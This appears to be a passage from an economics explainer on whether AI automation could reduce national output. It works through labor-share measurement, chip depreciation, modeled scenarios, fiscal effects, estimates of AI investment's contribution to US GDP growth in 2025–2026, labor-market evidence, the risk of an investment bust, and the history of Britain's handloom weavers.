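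American shareholders, however, do not seem to run down their wealth quickly. The top fifth of earners would need to spend far more than 0.8 cents of an extra dollar for "Robots Are Us" to describe them. Kotlikoff replies that the very rich may move capital abroad for their heirs to spend. That would reduce domestic investment and GDP, though the income would still count toward GNI as long as the owners remained residents. Foreign investors could also supply capital that young workers can no longer finance. Falling savings are therefore more likely to reduce output in a closed economy, or in the world as a whole, than in a country that attracts foreign capital.

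Capital can also shrink because AI makes older equipment obsolete. In one of Bayraktar's scenarios, depreciation rises from 6 to 19 percent a year, the capital stock falls by a fifth and output falls by 22 percent. Prices are flexible, so weak demand does not cause the fall. But much of it comes from two other assumptions, that the AI does only about a tenth of the work that low-skilled people stop doing and that it makes it harder for them to move into skilled jobs. If their chances of moving up did not change, the same amount of automation would raise output by 7 percent, even with the faster depreciation.

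### Signs that would tell the causes apart

A forecaster who expects real output to fall needs to say which of these mechanisms is at work, because they leave different traces.

| Mechanism | Conditions | What the data would show |
|---|---|---|
| Too little spending | Owners spend less than workers, wages or prices adjust slowly, and interest rates, governments and foreign buyers do not fill the gap | High unemployment, idle capacity, interest rates near zero |
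| Automation race | Many competing firms, displaced workers who recover only part of their pay, owners who spend little, and prices that do not fall enough | Profits lower than before the layoffs, most of all in industries with many small competitors |
| Too little saving | Workers finance most investment, owners run down their wealth, and foreign capital does not replace it | Low investment and low pay without high unemployment, and high returns on capital |
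| Faster obsolescence | AI shortens the life of existing capital by more than it raises productivity | Rising depreciation, and net output falling further than gross output |

Interest rates are probably the most useful of these signs. The natural rate falls when spending is too low, but when saving is too low, capital becomes scarce and its return rises. In the example economy the return rises by half, as capital income goes from 400 on a stock of 100 to 459 on a stock of 77. The timing also differs, because a fall in spending can cause a recession within months, while a fall in saving takes decades to reduce the capital stock. A fall in saving therefore cannot explain a forecast that output will drop by 2028.

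## Who receives the income

Most of the ways automation could lower output begin with income moving from one group to another. This shift does not change GDP by itself. In the example economy, income can move between workers and owners, between households or between countries while GDP stays at 1,000.

| | Wages | Profits | GDP | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
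| Firms pay workers 100 less for the same work | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accountants earn 50 less, nurses 50 more | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Foreign-owned firms displace local ones that earned 100 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 900 |

The labor share changes only in the first of the three shifts.

### Measuring the labor share

American workers received 53.0 percent of the output of the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020, according to S&P Global (2026).

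Earlier in 2026 the usual figure for the labor share was 54.1 percent, which Indeed Hiring Lab reported for the first quarter. The 1.1-point difference between that figure and 53.0 percent, now the record low, is partly due to revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics soon lowered its first-quarter estimate to 53.7 percent (Quartz, 2026), and in September it put the second quarter at 52.8 percent. It then revised its data back to 2021, which must have raised the second-quarter figure to at least 53.0 percent, since that is now the record low. Comparing figures from the same set of revised data is safer. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the labor share 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, or about 0.9 percentage points.

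A record low in the labor share is weak evidence about AI's effect, because the share began falling long before AI could have affected it. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) finds that the fall since the pandemic came from declines within industries and resembles the pattern after earlier recessions.

Other measures give very different levels, mainly because they treat four things differently.

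**Self-employment.** A shop owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the money invested in the shop. The bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector, and it counts the rest of their income as capital income. If employees earn $40 an hour and the owner works 2,000 hours and makes $100,000, then $80,000 is labor income. If employees' pay rises to $45, the owner's labor income becomes $90,000, even if the owner's hours and total income stay the same. DiSalvo and York estimate in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income* that this method counted less than a fifth of self-employment income as capital income in 1990 and counts about half today. Some of the long decline in the official labor share therefore comes from how the bureau divides this income.

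BEA generally counts shares given to employees as wages when they gain full ownership, and counts the gain on most stock options as wages when employees exercise them. Any later rise in the share price is a capital gain, which the accounts leave out. An engineer at an AI company can therefore become rich from stock pay without most of the money counting as labor income.

The nonfarm business sector produces about 76 percent of GDP. It excludes government and nonprofit organizations, where wages make up most of measured output, and the rent that statisticians estimate for homeowners, which is all capital income.

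The official measure of labor's share divides workers' pay by gross output. The 47 percent that workers do not receive is not all income for owners, because part of gross output replaces worn-out capital and part goes to the government as sales taxes and tariffs.

| Measure of the US labor share | Share | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of employees and the self-employed, as a share of nonfarm business output | 53.0% | Third |
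| Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income | 50.4% | Second |
| Employees' pay as a share of private income after depreciation, production taxes and corporate tax | 68.3% | Second |

The last two figures come from DiSalvo and York, who work at the Tax Foundation, a tax-policy think tank. On their net measure, the labor share rose from about 69 percent in the late 1940s to 75 percent in the 1970s and then fell back, so it is not at a record low. They are right that some income goes to neither workers nor owners. But their measure counts profits after corporate tax and wages before income tax, which makes capital's share look smaller. Adding corporate tax back to profits would lower the labor share to about 66 percent. Even on their figures, the share that clearly goes to capital has risen from 17 percent in 2000 to 22.6 percent.

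### Chips that wear out quickly

The choice between gross and net capital income matters more for AI than for most earlier technologies. Suppose an investor wants to earn 6.5 percent a year after depreciation. A building that costs 100 and lasts 50 years has to earn about 8.5 in its first year, of which 2 covers depreciation. A set of AI chips that costs 100 and lasts five years has to earn 26.5, of which 20 covers depreciation. The investor makes 6.5 either way, but the chips add about three times as much to gross capital income that year.

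In the example economy, gross profits are 400 and depreciation is 120, so owners' net income is 280. Suppose firms use AI to replace workers who earned 60, and the chips add 50 to yearly depreciation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 540 |
| Gross profits | 400 | 460 |
| Depreciation | 120 | 170 |
| Owners' net income | 280 | 290 |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Net domestic product | 880 | 830 |
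| Labor share, gross | 60% | 54% |
| Labor share, net | 68% | 65% |

Workers lose 60 and owners gain only 10. Most of what workers lose pays for new chips to replace the old ones. The gross capital share includes this replacement spending, so its six-point rise overstates the owners' gain. The people who make the chips earn income from this spending, but that income is already included in wages and profits.

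Most forecasting models have only one kind of capital, so they leave out differences in how fast capital wears out. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, all capital wears out at 5 percent a year. In their extreme scenario for 2030, capital income is 81 percent above the no-AI baseline before depreciation, and their figures imply that it roughly doubles after depreciation. If the additional capital had the same gross earnings but wore out at 15 percent a year, owners' net income would rise by only about 14 percent. Investors would probably not build so much capital for that return, so AI would have to earn more or firms would install less of it.

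### A larger economy with the same total pay

The extreme scenario also shows how much a stable total can hide. GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI baseline, and the labor share is 45 percent instead of 60. Total labor income, relative to the baseline, is

1.32 × 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.99,

or about 1 percent lower. Korinek and colleagues' own total is 0.5 percent higher than the baseline. It can be reproduced from wages and jobs. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, and employment is 8.4 percent lower because unemployment is 11.9 percent instead of 3.8:

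1.097 × 0.916 = 1.005.

The two results differ mainly because the inputs are rounded. In both, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all of the extra GDP goes to capital.

The scenario's labor share starts from a conventional value of 60 percent, so it is not directly comparable with the official 53.0 percent. The same proportional fall would lower the official share to about 40 percent.

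The total combines a large loss with a large gain. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers. The figures below are derived from the published percentages, for an economy that would have produced 1,000 without AI.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in cognitive occupations | 374 | 258 | −31% |
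| Pay in all other occupations | 226 | 345 | +53% |
| Capital income before depreciation | 400 | 726 | +81% |
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,324 | +32% |

(The three kinds of income in the scenario add up to 5 more than GDP because the published figures do not match exactly.)

In cognitive occupations, wages are 11.5 percent below the baseline and there are 21.5 percent fewer jobs, with one in six office workers unemployed. In other occupations, wages are 34 percent above the baseline because labor has become scarce.

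These figures describe occupations, not the people who started out in them. The scenario's employment figures imply that more than a third of the workers who leave cognitive jobs find work elsewhere. In the model, their earnings then count toward the other group, and they earn the higher wage immediately. Research on displaced workers suggests that this wage assumption is too generous, since many people who change jobs after a layoff earn less for years.

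How the loss is spread among cognitive workers depends on how quickly their wages adjust. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay per worker would be 42 percent below the baseline, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted more slowly, most of these workers could take a smaller pay cut while others earned no wages.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, but GDP has risen by almost three times as much as these workers have lost. The margin is smaller in another version of the model, where AI is less capable but most of its use replaces workers, and firms cannot easily add capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent above the baseline, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent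 of the gain. There is less to share when AI adds little to output, as with the barely cheaper AI in the accounting example.

### How profits reach households

All profits ultimately belong to someone, but households may wait a long time for the money, and some of it never appears in their recorded income.

A company can pay out its profits as dividends or keep them, for example to buy data centers or repay debt. BEA does not count the profits a company keeps, or any rise in its share price, as personal income. If the firms in the example keep all of their extra 100 in profits, the accounts show workers' income falling by 100 and no household's income rising.

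Workers receive some capital income through their pensions. National accounts generally record a pension fund's dividends as income of its members, who usually cannot spend the money until they retire. If the price of AI shares rises, workers who hold them in individual retirement accounts gain. In a traditional plan that promises a fixed pension, the gain mostly helps the employer, who can contribute less.

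ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, points out that homeowners also receive capital income, in the form of estimated rent on the homes they live in. In DiSalvo and York's figures, nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income clearly goes to capital, and this rent makes up 3.6 cents of that. Counting this rent makes capital income look more widely shared, but it provides no cash to a homeowner who loses their job.

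Distributional accounts divide national totals among households ranked by income or wealth. BEA's version divides personal income, so it leaves out retained profits. Some academic versions assign those profits to shareholders, so they show more income at the top. An AI boom in which companies reinvested most of their profits would look much less unequal in BEA's version than in those versions.

According to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which track household wealth, the richest 1 percent of households have in recent years held about half of the corporate shares and mutual funds that households own, and the poorer half have held about 1 percent. The richest tenth hold 87 percent, the figure Bayraktar uses. If the United States had 100 households and companies paid them an extra $100 in dividends, the ten richest would receive an average of $8.70 each and the other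 ninety about $0.14 each. These figures exclude shares held through pension plans, which are spread more widely, so they somewhat overstate how concentrated the gains would be.

### Taxes and transfers

The labor share measures income before taxes and transfers. Suppose automation has moved 100 from wages to profits in the example economy, so that each is 500. If the government taxes owners 100 and pays the money to displaced workers, workers can again spend 600. The transfer does not directly change GDP or the labor share, so displaced workers can fare very differently in two countries where both figures are the same.

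The same shift makes transfers harder to fund if the government taxes wages more heavily than profits. Suppose it takes 30 percent of wages and 20 percent of profits after depreciation. If 100 moves from wages to profits, wage tax falls by 30 and profit tax rises by 20, so revenue falls by 10 although GDP has not changed. Chips that wear out quickly reduce revenue further because their depreciation lowers taxable profits. In the chip example, wages fall by 60 and net profits rise by 10, so wage tax falls by 18, profit tax rises by 2, and revenue falls by 16.

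Growth can more than make up for the lost tax revenue. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if the economy would have produced 1,000 without AI, the government would collect about 46 more in revenue at the same tax rates. Restoring cognitive workers' pay would take a transfer of 116, or about 81 after the government taxed it like wages. The extra revenue would cover a little over half of the 81 if the government spent it on nothing else. The rest would require higher taxes on the people who had gained.

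*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the European Union, where most countries tax labor more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, and public services such as health care and education grow as people demand more of them. Tax revenue rises by less than output, and the budget deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of value added. Almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from the shift of income toward more lightly taxed capital. The rising relative cost of public services (Baumol's cost disease) adds less than 0.1 percentage points.

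If governments instead kept public services at their current size, the deficit would fall by 1.5 percent of value added. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would demand 11.3 percent. Bastani and colleagues' result is therefore a warning that taxes may not keep up with a growing economy, not a forecast that governments will become poorer. The model has no extra unemployment, so it leaves out the cost of benefits for displaced workers who cannot find jobs. It also assumes that cash benefits grow as fast as GDP. If governments tied them only to prices or wages, the savings would more than offset the increase in the deficit, but recipients would fall behind.

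### When the owners live abroad

Most countries will buy much of their AI from foreign companies. Whether the payments reduce GDP or only GNI depends on where the AI runs and who owns the company.

In another version of the example in which accounting firms paid 100 in wages, the AI company has few competitors and charges 80 for the service. All 80 is profit because the company has spare servers. The accounting firms keep the other 20, and the accountants stay idle.

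| Where the AI runs | Who owns the AI company | GDP | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At home | Foreigners | 1,000 | 920 |
| Abroad | Foreigners | 920 | 920 |
| Abroad | Residents | 920 | 1,000 |

A government that persuades a foreign AI company to build a data center in its country can therefore raise GDP by 80 without raising residents' income. In practice, the country would gain some construction work, a few jobs and perhaps some tax revenue. Residents' income would rise more if they owned shares in the company, even if all its servers were abroad.

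The price of the service matters as much as its location. If competition lowered the price to 20, the country would pay foreigners 60 less in either of the two cases where they own the company. If all the accountants found equally productive jobs, the country would be better off even if it paid foreigners 80.

GNI accounts for only some of foreigners' claims on profits. When a foreign parent company owns a local subsidiary, the subsidiary's profits count as income paid abroad even if it reinvests them locally. When many foreign investors each hold a small stake in a local company, only their dividends count as income paid abroad. So when American AI companies retain profits, much of the foreign shareholders' portion stays in US GNI.

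Bayraktar's model shows what foreign ownership means for savers. Automation creates extra profits, Π, and residents own a share θ of them. With capital of K earning an ordinary return of r, households earn

R = r + θΠ / K.

If households' capital of 4,000 earns 5 percent and automation adds profits of 80, the return on that capital is 7 percent when residents own all of the extra profits, 6 percent when they own half, and 5 percent when they own none.

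Foreign ownership also weakens public finances. In Bastani and colleagues' model, when foreign investors finance all the new capital, the deficit grows even if the government does not expand public services. Foreign owners spend their profits elsewhere, so the country collects no consumption tax on that spending. It also collects no tax on their capital income if governments tax investors where they live. The country would collect more if it taxed profits where firms earn them, but it may have few profits to tax if the AI runs abroad.

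## What the US accounts show about AI so far

By late 2026, AI had affected the US accounts mainly through the money companies spent to build it. There was much less evidence that it had replaced workers or made the economy more productive.

### How a data center enters GDP

A company's spending on a data center counts as investment, including the building, the power and cooling equipment, and the servers that hold the AI chips. The servers cost the most, and the majority are imported. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), traces the supply chain. American companies such as Nvidia design the chips, factories mostly in Asia make them, and many finished servers reach the United States from Mexico and Vietnam.

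Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that installing one rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and cooling. The rack itself accounts for about $3 million. If it is imported, investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million, so GDP rises by $1.5 million.

The rack can add more to GDP once it is running. Cloud companies rent out a similar one for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. All of that rent is final spending if households, the government or foreign customers pay it. It is also final spending when an AI company rents the rack to train a new model, because research and development counts as investment in the accounts. Rent that other American firms pay is an intermediate input, so it does not add to GDP directly.

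BEA's releases call imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". This subtraction does not mean that imports reduce output, although it leads many people to think so. Niu (2026) reports in *US third-quarter GDP growth revised up sharply to 4.3%*, written for the Chinese news service Cailian Press, that trade subtracted 3.21 percentage points from growth in the third quarter of 2026. It does not follow that the economy would otherwise have grown by 7.5 percent instead of 4.3. Without the imported servers, companies would have had much less to install in their data centers, so investment would have been lower too.

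BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 from 1.6 to 2.1 percent, mainly because BEA had lowered its estimate of imports. If buyers spent a given amount and less of it went to foreign producers, domestic producers must have supplied more. The revision corrected an estimate of what Americans had already produced, and does not imply that they would have produced more by importing less.

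US output can fall when a buyer switches from an American supplier to a foreign one, because the American supplier then produces less. This has probably been rare with AI servers, since the United States makes few of the parts.

### Estimates of AI's contribution to growth

A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If AI investment in the example economy is 20 out of 1,000 and grows by 30 percent, it contributes 0.6 percentage points. If it then stays at 26, it contributes nothing the following year, even though firms are spending as much as before.

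The US accounts have no separate category for AI, so economists have to choose which categories to count. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, and subtracts net imports of computers and parts. According to its results, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, AI-related investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports. In the previous quarter, investment added 0.75 points but net imports offset 0.61, leaving a contribution of only 0.14 points.

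Other estimates cover different periods and categories. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a St. Louis Fed analysis, also covers research and development. ING economist James Knightley compares several definitions in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026). Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing* (2026), which collects estimates for 2025, includes one from Goldman Sachs of about zero after subtracting imports.

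| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Above 1 point in the first quarter | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| Rubinton and Patro | Quarters of 2025 | 0.48 to 1.30 points | Not given |
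| Goldman Sachs, in Peerlabs | 2025 | Not given | About 0 |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44 to 50 percent of growth | 36 percent of growth |

Imports explain most of the disagreement. In the first quarter of 2025, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 104 percent, while imports of computers grew at 236 percent. Figures that don't subtract imports show how much AI adds to total spending, including spending on goods made in Taiwan or Mexico. Subtracting imports gives a closer measure of how much AI adds to American production.

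Economists also differ on which imports to subtract. Soto and colleagues count only a fraction of computer imports, because some are laptops for households rather than AI investment. The fraction is capital goods' share of all imported capital and consumer goods. If it were 60 percent, counting every imported computer would raise the first-quarter drag from 0.45 to 0.75 points and cut AI's contribution from 0.73 to 0.43. In *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026), Menzie Chinn subtracts imported semiconductors as well as computers and finds that investment and imports roughly cancel out in most quarters.

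The choice of categories matters less, but it tends to raise the estimates. Software investment includes payroll programs, and power facilities serve factories and homes as well as data centers. Knightley's broadest definition includes medical instruments and photocopiers. He lowers his figure of 36 percent to "around a third" because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

Shares of growth can mislead when growth is low. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. This widely quoted figure does not subtract imports, and it covers a period when the rest of the economy was weak. In mid-2026, BEA put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 0.5 percent. Without subtracting imports, AI-related investment would have accounted for 150 percent of that growth.

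Revisions also change the shares. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* quotes the Fed note's first-quarter estimate as 0.63 points out of 1.6, based on earlier data. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) now puts growth in that quarter at 2.5 percent. Dividing 0.73 by 2.5 gives 29 percent, but the 0.73 comes from older data and may also have changed.

Carpinelli and colleagues also measure production directly, by adding up the value added of computer makers, data processors and computer services firms. This gives a contribution of about 0.5 points in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, compared with 0.3 and 0.6 from investment minus imports. Value added includes the services that existing data centers sell, which investment figures leave out, but it also includes a lot of ordinary computing work.

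The estimates suggest that AI investment directly added a few tenths of a percentage point to US growth in 2025 and probably more in early 2026. Even by the larger estimates, most growth came from other spending. Carpinelli and colleagues find that consumer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.4 in the third, several times as much as technology investment.

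### What growth would have been without AI

These contributions don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Suppose GDP in the example economy grows from 1,000 to 1,020, and AI investment after imports accounts for 8 of the 20, so it contributes 0.8 percentage points to growth.

AI's contribution to GDP growth can be 0.8 points in two cases where its effect differs. If the AI boom displaced other projects worth 6 by raising interest rates and drawing away electricians, GDP would have grown by 1.8 percent without AI, so AI's effect was only 0.2 points. If the boom displaced no other projects, and rising share prices led households to consume 5 more, GDP would have grown by 0.7 percent without AI, so the effect was 1.3 points.

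There is some evidence for both. Knightley finds that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row, from late 2024 to early 2026, and thinks spending on AI may have crowded it out. But some of it might have fallen anyway. For example, construction of other technology plants declined as federal subsidies for chip factories ran out.

Higher share prices have probably raised consumption. Knightley calculates that household financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That makes about $500 billion, which he divides over the whole period to get $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP. Economists more often treat such a figure as extra spending in every year that wealth stays higher. By that method, consumption is now about $500 billion a year higher,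 or 1.5 percent of GDP. Both estimates of AI's effect are probably too high because they are based on the entire rise in financial assets, including any part that AI didn't cause.

A data center raises GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later wants its services, so AI investment's contribution to GDP does not show that AI is useful. Economists have to look at jobs and productivity to find out whether AI is changing how the economy works.

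### Output, jobs and productivity in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that private demand, which excludes trade, inventories and government spending, grew at 5.8 percent. Consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, and the strong growth could give the Federal Reserve more room to raise interest rates. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9 percent growth for the fourth quarter.

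These figures show neither a fall in output nor a demand shortfall. When an economy has too little spending, inflation is normally low and the central bank is considering rate cuts. The figures are little help in predicting what happens after the investment boom ends, which is when problems begin in Fornaro and Wolf's model.

The job market is harder to interpret. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Both could happen because the labor force shrank by 178,000 that month, part of a decline of 1 million over the past year. Some economists conclude that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But the unemployment rate excludes people who lose a job and stop looking for another, so a low rate can hide some displacement.

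Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour of work buys less than it did a year earlier. The labor share is also at a record low. Workers can lose income in these ways without being displaced, and neither figure separates AI's effect from other causes.

If AI were replacing large numbers of workers while output grew, output per hour should rise quickly. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and Dow Jones' *US-Produktivität steigt stärker als bisher angenommen* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since raised that estimate. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the gain over the whole year was a more ordinary 2.1 percent, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

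The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* puts the probability that the United States has entered a period of high productivity growth at 25 percent. Output per hour can rise just because workers have more equipment, including data centers. Total factor productivity removes that effect by measuring how efficiently an economy uses labor and capital together. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that total factor productivity has grown 1.11 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent.

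In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly as it stood in June. They find that AI use is growing rapidly, although most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on productivity look small so far, and recent productivity gains probably come from causes that predate generative AI. The clearest effect outside investment is on prices. Data centers have pushed up the price of memory chips, and software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. Together these increases have raised headline inflation. Forecasts that AI will make things cheaper may still prove right.

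Industry figures also show little change. Soto and colleagues compare industries that are highly exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, with less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but that gap already existed and the trends have been fairly steady. A widening gap would be better evidence of AI's effect. Soto and colleagues suggest that firms may not benefit much from doing one task faster if other steps still hold up the work.

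Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on employment as small and mixed, with some evidence of an impact on young workers and a few narrow occupations. If fewer companies hired beginners, layoff figures would not show it. Knightley reports that 9.7 percent of recent graduates aged 20 to 24 were unemployed in July, compared with 2.7 percent of all graduates, but new graduates usually have more trouble finding work.

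Researchers disagree about why young workers are struggling. Studies that Meng and Chen review find that employment of people in their early twenties has fallen by 12 to 19 percent in the occupations or industries most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Part of the 19 percent decline began before generative AI, and one study attributes up to a quarter of the 12 percent decline to monetary policy. Young workers in these jobs also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. In their main model, Highfill and Samuels find that AI is associated with a shift toward younger and less educated workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

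Companies' stated reasons for layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. By mid-2026, AI had been the most common reason given for announced layoffs for five months in a row, and employers had cited it for 112,713 job cuts, less than 0.1 percent of the labor force. Employers may overstate AI's role to impress investors, or understate it to avoid driving away staff and applicants.

### How much job loss could the studies have missed?

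Several studies compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI and find no clear difference. That could mean AI has eliminated few jobs, or that the estimates are too imprecise to detect the loss. Meng and Chen work out how much job loss would be compatible with the data.

In surveys, American workers reported spending 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. During the period covered by Meng and Chen's first comparison, workers' answers implied that each hour spent using AI saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. If employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, an occupation whose workers spent 10 percent of their hours using AI would lose about 3.6 percent of its jobs.

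Meng and Chen then use the government's monthly household survey to re-estimate a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale. The results do not rule out an employment loss of up to about 3.9 percent in such an occupation, so they are compatible both with no job loss and with all the reported time savings having turned into lower employment. A second comparison does not rule out a loss of up to 4.5 percent, which is more than the 3.5 percent loss that would result if all the saved time became lower employment.

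A third comparison follows 686 occupations from 2022 to 2025. Its margin of error would have to be 51 to 64 percent smaller to rule out that all the saved time turned into job losses.

The first result is close and rests on strong assumptions. Meng and Chen assume that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure and that employers respond the same way in every occupation. They also made some choices after seeing the results. Their finding is a reason not to treat "no clear effect" as "no effect", but it is not evidence that the losses happened.

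Even in the worst case, fewer people would be out of work than the estimates suggest. Workers report saving roughly 2 percent of their hours. If AI had reduced employment across the economy by that much, about 3 million people would have lost work. If all of them were still looking for a job, they would make up almost half of the unemployed. Many would probably have found other jobs or left the labor force instead. When people move from exposed occupations to other work, the employment gap between the two groups of occupations widens even though nobody is unemployed. Those who moved may still have taken a pay cut, which these employment comparisons do not measure.

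### An investment bust

Economists who answered the FT-Booth survey at the end of November 2026 most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Asked what would cause it, they pointed to a collapse in AI spending.

A recession caused by an AI investment bust would not support Citrini's memo, which describes nearly the opposite. In the memo, AI works so well that companies no longer need their office staff, and AI investment stays strong as the recession begins. In an investment bust, companies stop building because AI earns less than they had hoped or because they can no longer borrow enough to continue. Construction workers and equipment suppliers would lose work first, even if AI had replaced nobody.

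Suppose firms in the example economy cancel 30 of AI investment, including 20 that they would have spent on imported servers. Spending on domestic goods falls by 10. Households consume 70 cents of each dollar of income, so if interest rates do not change, output ends up about 33 lower (10 / 0.3). Wages fall by 20 and profits by 13, so the labor share stays at 60 percent. If all 30 had gone to domestic producers, output would have fallen by 100. Imports make the boom look smaller in GDP, and they also mean that foreign producers would bear much of the loss in a bust.

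The direct effect in the United States might therefore be moderate. The largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. If they spent all of it in the United States and two-thirds went to imports, the increase would add about 0.5 percent to GDP. Canceling the increase would remove that growth but would not by itself make output fall. AI investment would subtract from growth only if companies spent less than they do now.

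Falling share prices could do more damage. Chinn estimates that if household wealth merely stopped growing in real terms, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, so a collapse in AI spending could easily coincide with a stock market crash. AI companies also depend on one another for money. Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion in corporate commitments, some of them to firms that buy its chips, so trouble at one company could quickly reduce orders at others. The boom is also concentrated in certain firms. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* finds that in the first three quarters of 2025, investment grew about 25 percentage points faster at firms optimistic about AI than at other firms.

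Whether the spending can continue depends on what data centers earn. At the lowest rent that Carpinelli and colleagues quote, a $4.5 million rack that costs $0.2 million a year to run pays for itself in about eight months. If rents fell by three-quarters, payback would take about three years. If the rack also stood idle half the time, payback would take seven years, which is probably longer than the chips would last. Today's high rents are a good reason to keep building, but they may not last if the number of data centers increases greatly.

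A bust could also make it easier to replace workers with AI later. The servers would still exist, and owners with unused capacity would have reason to rent it out cheaply. Firms that had found AI too expensive might then start automating while construction workers and engineers were looking for new jobs.

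## Did output fall in past waves of automation?

US national accounts cover only a few years of generative AI, so older technologies are the best evidence on whether automation can lower a country's output. A fall in output while machines were spreading does not prove that automation caused it, because bank failures, wars and bad harvests also lower output. American farming is the hardest case to judge because farm incomes collapsed during the Great Depression.

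### Handloom weavers and Engels' pause

Around 1820, about 240,000 people in Britain wove cotton on handlooms, roughly 4 percent of the workforce. By 1850 only about 43,000 did, according to estimates that originated with the statistician George Henry Wood, and factories were running about 250,000 power looms.

The weavers lost most of their income before they lost their work. They earned roughly 20 shillings a week around 1805, about 8 in 1820 and about 6 in 1830. Power looms cannot explain most of the early fall, because Britain had only about 14,000 of them in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up, including soldiers returning from the Napoleonic Wars. Power looms kept pay from recovering and then eliminated the trade. The industry meanwhile grew, and British mills used about five times as much raw cotton in 1850 as in 1820.

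Output also grew faster than pay in the economy as a whole. Allen (2005), in *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, finds that GDP per worker rose 37 percent between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. From the middle of the century, wages grew in line with productivity. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) points out that the United States has had a roughly similar pattern of stagnant wages and soaring profits in recent decades.

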